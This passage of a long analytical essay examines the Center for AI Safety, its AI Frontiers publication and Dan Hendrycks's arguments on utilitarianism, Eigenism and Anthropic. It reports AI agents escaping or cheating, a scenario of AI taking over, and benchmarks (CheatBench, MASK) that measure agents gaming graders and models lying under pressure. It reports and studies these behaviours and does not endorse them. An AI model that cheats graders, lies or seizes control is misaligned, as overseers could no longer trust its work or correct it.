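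Hadfield and colleagues also suggest "model deployment cards", regular reports on how models behave after release, because companies' pre-release tests can miss rare behaviour. The cards would cover misuse by customers as well as attempts by agents inside the company to escape or cheat. To stop rogue agents from gathering wealth, payment systems could limit what agents may do, and developers could train agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a human tells them to use it. Hadfield and colleagues are undecided about legal personhood, which would let an agent sue and be sued. It could make contracts with agents easier, but owners might use it to avoid liability.

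A commenter on the AI Frontiers newsletter version objected that European law already answers part of the question. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system or substantially changes it takes on the duties of the system's provider. The commenter conceded that this rule covers only high-risk systems and doesn't help two agents identify each other. The rule also assigns responsibility once the parties are known, while Agent ID would help to find them.

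Another commenter objected, more seriously, that a malicious agent can avoid registration. The scheme would then depend on banks, chip suppliers and others refusing to deal with unregistered agents. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for such risky transactions, but their concrete design makes checking an ID optional.

### From utilitarianism to human replacement

Hadfield and colleagues did not address whether AI agents might deserve rights for their own sake. Two weeks later AI Frontiers published Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion*, in which he warns about people who think they do and would give AI wellbeing the same weight as human wellbeing.

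Hendrycks argues against total utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing without regard to species. Under this view, if AI systems become sentient, their pleasure counts as much as a human's. They might also feel far more pleasure for the same amount of energy and could be far more numerous. The largest total might then come from giving AI systems all the resources and humans none. He cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss such "super-beneficiaries" and consider a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of resources.

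Hendrycks argues that many influential employees of AI companies hold utilitarian views or lean towards them. He imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control, and that some employees see this as a terrible loss of future wellbeing. They might then release AI systems that have utilitarian values and are able to take over, accepting some risk of human extinction even if they don't want it. He therefore calls utilitarianism an "insider threat" and suggests that the government block its influence once AI research depends less on individual staff.

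The evidence about what employees believe is thin. Hendrycks's only figures are guesses by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Critch thinks roughly 10% of people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than humans, and about another 5% would accept it because they expect AI to be better at surviving. Even if Critch is right, his figures don't measure how many employees are utilitarians, or how many would act on such a view.

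The rest is personal ties and quotations. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of effective altruism organisations who now works at Anthropic, once shared a house with Dario Amodei and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. These ties show that Anthropic's leaders are close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, but not what they would do if human survival and total wellbeing conflicted. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. The two people he quotes on handing control to AI, Matthew Adelstein and Tom Davidson, have worked at a think tank called Forethought, not at an AI company.

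*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses this view. It argues that AIs could wipe out humanity and still build a great civilisation, so not all future value would be lost. Hendrycks has shown that some people find this reasoning attractive, but not that it guides decisions at any AI company.

Members of the forum answered him in a thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One wrote that someone who wants a universe of happy AIs still has to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Otherwise the AI might pursue an arbitrary goal and make nobody happy. Another member replied that a misaligned AI could still be good at increasing its own wellbeing. The alignment problem is a strong reason for utilitarians not to rush, but it doesn't remove the danger Hendrycks describes, since the employees in his scenario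 believe their AI already has the right values.

Another reply was that effective altruists work "almost obsessively" to prevent human extinction. Hendrycks had partly anticipated this. Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished risks to all intelligent life that began on Earth from risks to humans alone, and a utilitarian could care mainly about the first. But in practice, work to stop AI from seizing power protects humans under either definition. The same commenter added that utilitarians may doubt that AIs can feel anything, or expect them to suffer, and so want humans to stay in charge.

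The commenter was also annoyed that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because it leads to a conclusion he dislikes, since slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. This is a fair criticism of the essay's philosophy, which relies on most people finding utilitarian conclusions appalling. The criticism is weaker against Hendrycks's political argument that a small group shouldn't gamble with everyone's lives without their consent, even if its moral theory is correct.

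### Eigenism as the alternative

Hendrycks's replacement for utilitarianism is a theory he had published a few months earlier. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that people and AIs should weight the wellbeing of others by how closely connected they are to them. For an agent with identity $u$, the value of an outcome is

$$S_u = \sum_i c_u(i) \cdot w(i),$$

where $w(i)$ is the wellbeing of a person, animal or AI, and $c_u(i)$ is their connectedness to the agent, between 0 and 1. An egoist gives everyone else a weight of zero, and a utilitarian gives all sentient beings the same weight.

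To measure connectedness, Hendrycks treats an identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, habits and values. All who carry a piece share the credit for it equally. A memory that only a married couple have counts half for each of them, while speaking English adds almost nothing to anyone's weight because a billion people share the credit. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* also applies the theory to AI safety, explaining that an AI with years of private history with one person would lose part of itself if that person died, and so would have its own reason to protect them.

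The sharing rule is meant to prevent replacement by sheer numbers. Suppose a community of $N$ people adds $M$ barely happy AIs that have only general knowledge in common with it. If this knowledge makes up a fraction $g$ of the community's identity, the newcomers contribute at most

$$\frac{M}{N+M} \cdot g \cdot w_{\text{low}}.$$

This never exceeds $g \cdot w_{\text{low}}$, however large $M$ becomes. The newcomers even lower the total, because they take a share of the credit from happier people.

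But *Suicidal Compassion* is about blissful AIs, and the formula puts no limit on bliss. If general knowledge makes up 1% of the community's identity, AIs that carry only this 1% would be worth more than the humans they replaced if they were over 100 times as happy. The AI in Hendrycks's example feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human can. He says it would have no connection to the community, but an AI trained on human writing would surely have some. In an appendix, he offers a version of the formula in which extra happiness counts for less and less. That would make replacement harder to justify, but he regards it as optional.

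Hendrycks also estimates connectedness weights for a typical person. The person's own weight is 0.577, a spouse's is 0.093 and a best friend's is 0.020. A close AI companion, if sentient, gets 0.070, more than a parent. The person's own weight is about 900 billion times that of one stranger abroad. The family dog gets 0.0038, and all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together get 0.0049, so a given improvement in the dog's life counts about three quarters as much as the same improvement in the lives of all those strangers.

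A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* called this result repugnant and pointed out that it contradicts common sense, which Hendrycks says Eigenism matches. Hendrycks describes the figures as illustrative and admits they rest partly on guesses. He adds that people have stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone benefits from a society that condemns cruelty. But that reason appeals to self-interest, so it is weakest when the victims are far away and nobody will find out.

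*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post by a philosophy blogger, argues that the theory gives the wrong reason even when it gives the right answer, since people should help their families for their families' sake. The post also attacks the sharing rule, which Hendrycks uses to explain why an AI that makes 1,000 identical copies of itself loses almost nothing when 999 of them shut down. It objects that, by the same rule, making a million copies of someone being tortured adds almost nothing bad to the world, because the copies only divide the weight that the first victim already had.

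## Is it an open forum, and has CAIS moved away from research?

Most of Hendrycks's critics have answered him at RAND and MIRI, on the Effective Altruism Forum, or in newsletter comments, rather than in AI Frontiers. They may simply have published where they already had readers. But AI Frontiers calls itself a platform for debate, so it is fair to ask how much its editor's ideas are debated there and whether it mainly serves CAIS.

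There is a good case that AI Frontiers is an open forum. Anyone with relevant expertise can submit an article, most authors work outside CAIS, and the editors invite readers who disagree to pitch a reply. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #51*, which introduced the publication, said the subject needed "a forum for varied viewpoints and expertise". CAIS already had a newsletter and a blog, so it didn't need a new publication to spread its own opinions.

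The argument against calling AI Frontiers an open forum starts with CAIS's control over it. CAIS pays for the publication, the director of CAIS edits it, and staff members write some of the essays. An editor can also promote a cause by choosing which outsiders to publish, so a long list of outside authors is weak evidence of openness on its own.

### Who writes the essays

Three of the six essays that CAIS recommended at launch had an author on the staff of CAIS or AI Frontiers. Corin Katzke, who wrote for the CAIS newsletter, co-wrote one. Jason Hausenloy, a staff writer, co-wrote another and wrote a third alone.

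By 2026 the share was much smaller, at two of 17 essays across two periods. On 19 November the website listed its 13 latest essays, which go back to about late August. Hendrycks is an author of two, and none of the other 11 has a first-named author who appears on the AI Frontiers team page. For the start of the year, the Center for AI Safety's podcast feed, *AI Frontiers*, lists four essays published between 28 January and 2 March, none of them by anyone on the team. A team member, Laura Hiscott, wrote the essay just before those four, which argued against selling advanced Nvidia chips to China.

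Two is a minimum, because the website's list gives only the first author of each essay. It credits the essay on AI agents to Gillian Hadfield alone, although she wrote it with Hendrycks and Leo Wu of CAIS, and other essays may have co-authors from CAIS. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is also unclear. Lachlan Carroll, who argued in one of the 11 that the federal government should fund start-ups working on AI resilience, is one of many co-authors of a 2025 CAIS benchmark, though that doesn't make him an employee. Counting him as an insider would raise the share to three in 13, which is still less than half of what it was at the launch.

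### Essays that disagree with the editor

The best evidence of openness is Jason Ross Arnold's August 2025 essay on how hard it is to monitor a rival's progress. Hendrycks published it even though it raises a serious objection to MAIM, his best-known proposal, because deterrence can't work without such monitoring.

Several of the 2026 essays also depart from his views or his emphasis:

- Heather Alexander opposes bills in several American states that would ban legal status for AI and reject the possibility that it could be conscious. She wants to keep the options open, while Hendrycks fears that AI rights would cost humans their control.
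- Jeff Sebo separates consciousness, sentience and agency as three reasons why an AI might matter morally, and suggests that an AI could have one without the others. His essay came directly after *Suicidal Compassion*, in which Hendrycks treats concern for AI wellbeing mainly as a danger.
- Sumnima Singh argues that researchers pay too much attention to novices, because experts with AI could be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Hiscott had based their warning about virology on the hundreds of millions of ordinary people who use chatbots.
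- Garrison Lovely, in an excerpt from a book, argues that it is entirely possible to stop the race to build human-level AI, and that business interests stand in the way.

Other authors' views are closer to the editor's. Jim Shinn, for example, presents deterrence as a starting point for cooperation between the United States and China, and MAIM is the first topic listed on his essay.

None of these essays names Hendrycks as its target in its title or summary. The gap is most noticeable after *Suicidal Compassion*, which drew sharp replies on the Effective Altruism Forum. None of the eight essays that AI Frontiers published in the following ten weeks sets out to defend utilitarianism or effective altruism, and the last one attacks effective altruism again. On this subject, readers of AI Frontiers have mostly heard from Hendrycks's side. Perhaps nobody submitted a good defence, but outsiders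 can't tell because they don't see what the editors turn down.

### Control and disclosure

The staff of AI Frontiers and CAIS overlap heavily. AI Frontiers lists seven team members, six of whom have written papers on CAIS's *AI Safety Research* page. The exception is Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, who in November 2026 signed a public statement against Anthropic that CAIS had organised. Hiscott writes the CAIS newsletter with Hendrycks and contributes to AI Frontiers. Apple's podcast site credits *AI Frontiers* to the Center for AI Safety.

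AI Frontiers is open about its funding, but it doesn't describe any arrangement that would keep CAIS out of editorial decisions. Such an arrangement would be hard to design while the same person runs both.

AI Frontiers discloses less about ties to companies. Hendrycks's biography there doesn't mention the advisory roles at xAI and Scale AI listed in his AI2050 profile, though he may have given up one or both since. A sentence in the biography could clarify this. If he still advises xAI, readers of *Suicidal Compassion* should know, because the essay warns about utilitarians at AI companies and lists xAI's competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind among its topics.

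AI Frontiers therefore resembles an opinion magazine owned by an advocacy group. Outsiders write most of it and can contradict the owner, but the owner decides how often that happens. A reader can take Alexander's or Sebo's essay as the author's own view, but the selection as a whole is not a neutral sample of what experts think.

### New staff and campaigns at CAIS

CAIS has changed a good deal since AI Frontiers launched. It now has more people whose job is to persuade the public and officials, which raises the suspicion that it is giving up research for campaigning.

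The change began shortly before AI Frontiers launched. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, came out in March 2025, and the group's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, promoted it. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, called the paper "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action". CAIS later hired the journalist John Sherman to lead its public engagement and, in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, promised to turn AI risk into "a kitchen-table conversation".

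The largest expansion came in June 2026. CAIS created the post of president and appointed Devin Kim, an early xAI employee who had led work on the tools and research infrastructure for its Grok models. CAIS says Kim leads its research, strategy, and dealings with policymakers and national security officials. The same month, CAIS hired Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, as head of public engagement. Kim said CAIS had long led in research and was ready to do the same with its "impact on policy and culture".

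CAIS also founded the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress understand advanced AI. Its first projects concern how to secure advanced models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and how AI affects stability between states. Isaac Harris, who commanded a Navy destroyer and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China, runs it. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a former acting Secretary of Commerce. The institute describes itself as an "independently governed affiliate" that CAIS funds. It has since appointed 14 fellows, including, it says, a former CIA analyst who spent ten years following China's semiconductor industry. These people can reach officials who would never read a paper on machine learning, but their appointments aren't evidence that any official has changed a policy because of them.

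Other projects are for the general public. The Center for AI Safety's *Newsroom* describes three initiatives, launched within about a week, to get online creators, musicians and Hollywood to talk about AI risk and increase the pressure for regulation. It also announces a dashboard that combines job cuts attributed to AI with average salaries to estimate the lost wages per person in each American state. CAIS had campaigned before, with its 2023 statement on extinction and its support for the Californian bill SB 1047, but it now has far more staff and more ways to campaign.

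### The statement against Anthropic

The campaigning became most confrontational with *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation in its own interest. The signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

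CAIS was slow to make its role in the statement clear. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had "joined" a coalition. The statement's website lists Hendrycks last among its prominent signatories and doesn't identify who wrote the text, though the contact addresses belong to CAIS. The next day, Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that CAIS had organised the statement. CAIS itself had said so by 24 November, when Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that it had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

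The coalition is unusually broad. It includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed, as did people who want to pause AI development. A few signatories run AI companies, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now heads River AI. The website gives their affiliations, so readers can consider their interests.

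The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* aimed to make it easier for people to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It accused nobody, and Dario Amodei signed it, but the new statement attacks his company. The new statement's wording is also close to that of Hendrycks's essay on utilitarianism. The signatories reject an attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good", and Hendrycks, in a comment that Constantin quotes, warned against a company persuading itself that "its own dominance is the greater good".

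To support the accusation, CAIS says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The first two charges concern a conflict between what Anthropic says and does, and they are serious for a company that asks people to trust it on safety. But they don't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors. The introduction to the statement acknowledges that these companies are in the same race and criticises Anthropic for being the one that calls itself a safety company.

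An earlier assessment by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI companies closely, is more mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but still considers that culture inadequate. Mowshowitz thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. He partly supports CAIS on lobbying. He found a leaked Anthropic draft for a federal AI law stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would have overridden so much state law, he did not think it clearly better than no new law.

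The statement had little visible effect on investors. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. But investors had only a day to react, and the organisers may have cared more about the public and about people considering a job at Anthropic.

### The dispute over effective altruism

On the day the shares began trading, AI Frontiers published a related attack, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). It argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should lead the opposition instead. The essay combines the complaint about Anthropic with Hendrycks's complaint in September that some people in the industry would accept a future without humans. By publishing it that day, AI Frontiers added to its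 owner's campaign when public interest was greatest. The timing doesn't prove that CAIS planned the essay and the statement together, since any editor might run a piece on Anthropic that day.

Williams is right that the ties exist. Besides the family connection between Holden Karnofsky and Anthropic's leaders, people move from the movement's institutions to the company. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he would help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models after almost seven years at the foundation, where he came to lead a team studying the potential impact of advanced AI. Some effective altruists also worry about the money, because they expect newly rich Anthropic employees to fund technical safety work and not political campaigns against the industry.

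Such people may still oppose the companies. Someone who joins Anthropic to make its models safer may be wrong about how much one employee can change, but that is a disagreement about strategy and doesn't prove a conflict of interest. The Center for AI Safety reported on 10 November that AI safety advocates were clashing over strategy. They disagree partly over whether to improve the leading companies from within or to turn the public and governments against them.

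Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the signatories, addresses the best argument for working from within in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). AI companies say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares admits that he isn't sure what is right in that situation, but he argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence for this reason must also do everything possible to end the race, and that Anthropic doesn't. His argument is more careful than the statement he signed, and harder for Anthropic to answer, because it accepts the company's own view of its situation.

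### How much research CAIS still publishes

If campaigning had replaced research, CAIS should be publishing fewer papers. Its research page divides them into technical papers, which test or improve AI systems, and conceptual ones, which cover subjects such as strategy and ethics. By the dates on that page, the numbers since 2023 are:

| Year | Technical | Conceptual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
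| 2024 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2025 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2026 so far | 3 | 2 | 5 |

CAIS's most productive year for technical work was 2025, when it also released *Superintelligence Strategy* and launched AI Frontiers. It released the strategy paper on the same day as MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, and presented both in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. The drop in papers in 2026 fits better with the suspicion that CAIS has moved away from research. Only one of that year's papers appeared after Kim became president. But research takes months, so the new managers can hardly have caused much of the drop, and the total for 2024 was almost as low. Paper counts are also a rough measure, since one paper may take a few weeks and another a year, and they don't show how CAIS divides its money and staff.

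The 2026 papers include substantial technical work. *CheatBench*, published in September, gives AI agents difficult assignments along with opportunities to cheat, such as finding hidden answers or manipulating the grading, and measures how often they cheat. Another team trained language models to treat political topics more consistently, because a bias can be impossible to see without comparing several answers. Kim co-authored that paper, which came out shortly before he became president.

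He also worked on a study of "functional wellbeing", meaning how far models behave as though some experiences are good for them and others bad. The researchers found that different measures of it agreed more in larger models. They also developed inputs, called "euphorics", that increase it. They don't claim that current models are conscious. Hendrycks is also an author, and the paper is in some tension with *Suicidal Compassion*, because it gives people who care about AI happiness a way to measure and increase it. If CAIS chose its research only to support its campaigns, it would have had little reason to publish this paper.

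Still, CAIS's research subjects have moved closer to public debate. In 2024 it worked mostly on technical defences, such as making models resist attacks or removing dangerous knowledge from them. More recent subjects, such as political bias and the feelings of chatbots, are easier to explain to a newspaper reader. The conceptual papers are closer still to advocacy. CAIS counts both *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Eigenism* as research, and Hendrycks based an AI Frontiers essay on each.

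On this evidence, CAIS has taken up public argument without giving up research, though most of its recent senior appointments are in operations, communications and policy. When it hired Phil Lau, a former Google executive, to run its operations, CAIS said it was expanding both its research agenda and its work with people outside AI safety. Its five papers in 2026 don't yet show an expanded research agenda.

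Some of CAIS's clearest influence so far has also come from its research. CAIS says xAI added safeguards to its models because of the virology benchmark. In 2026 the European Commission appointed Mantas Mazeika, a CAIS research scientist and co-author of many of its technical papers, to the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act.
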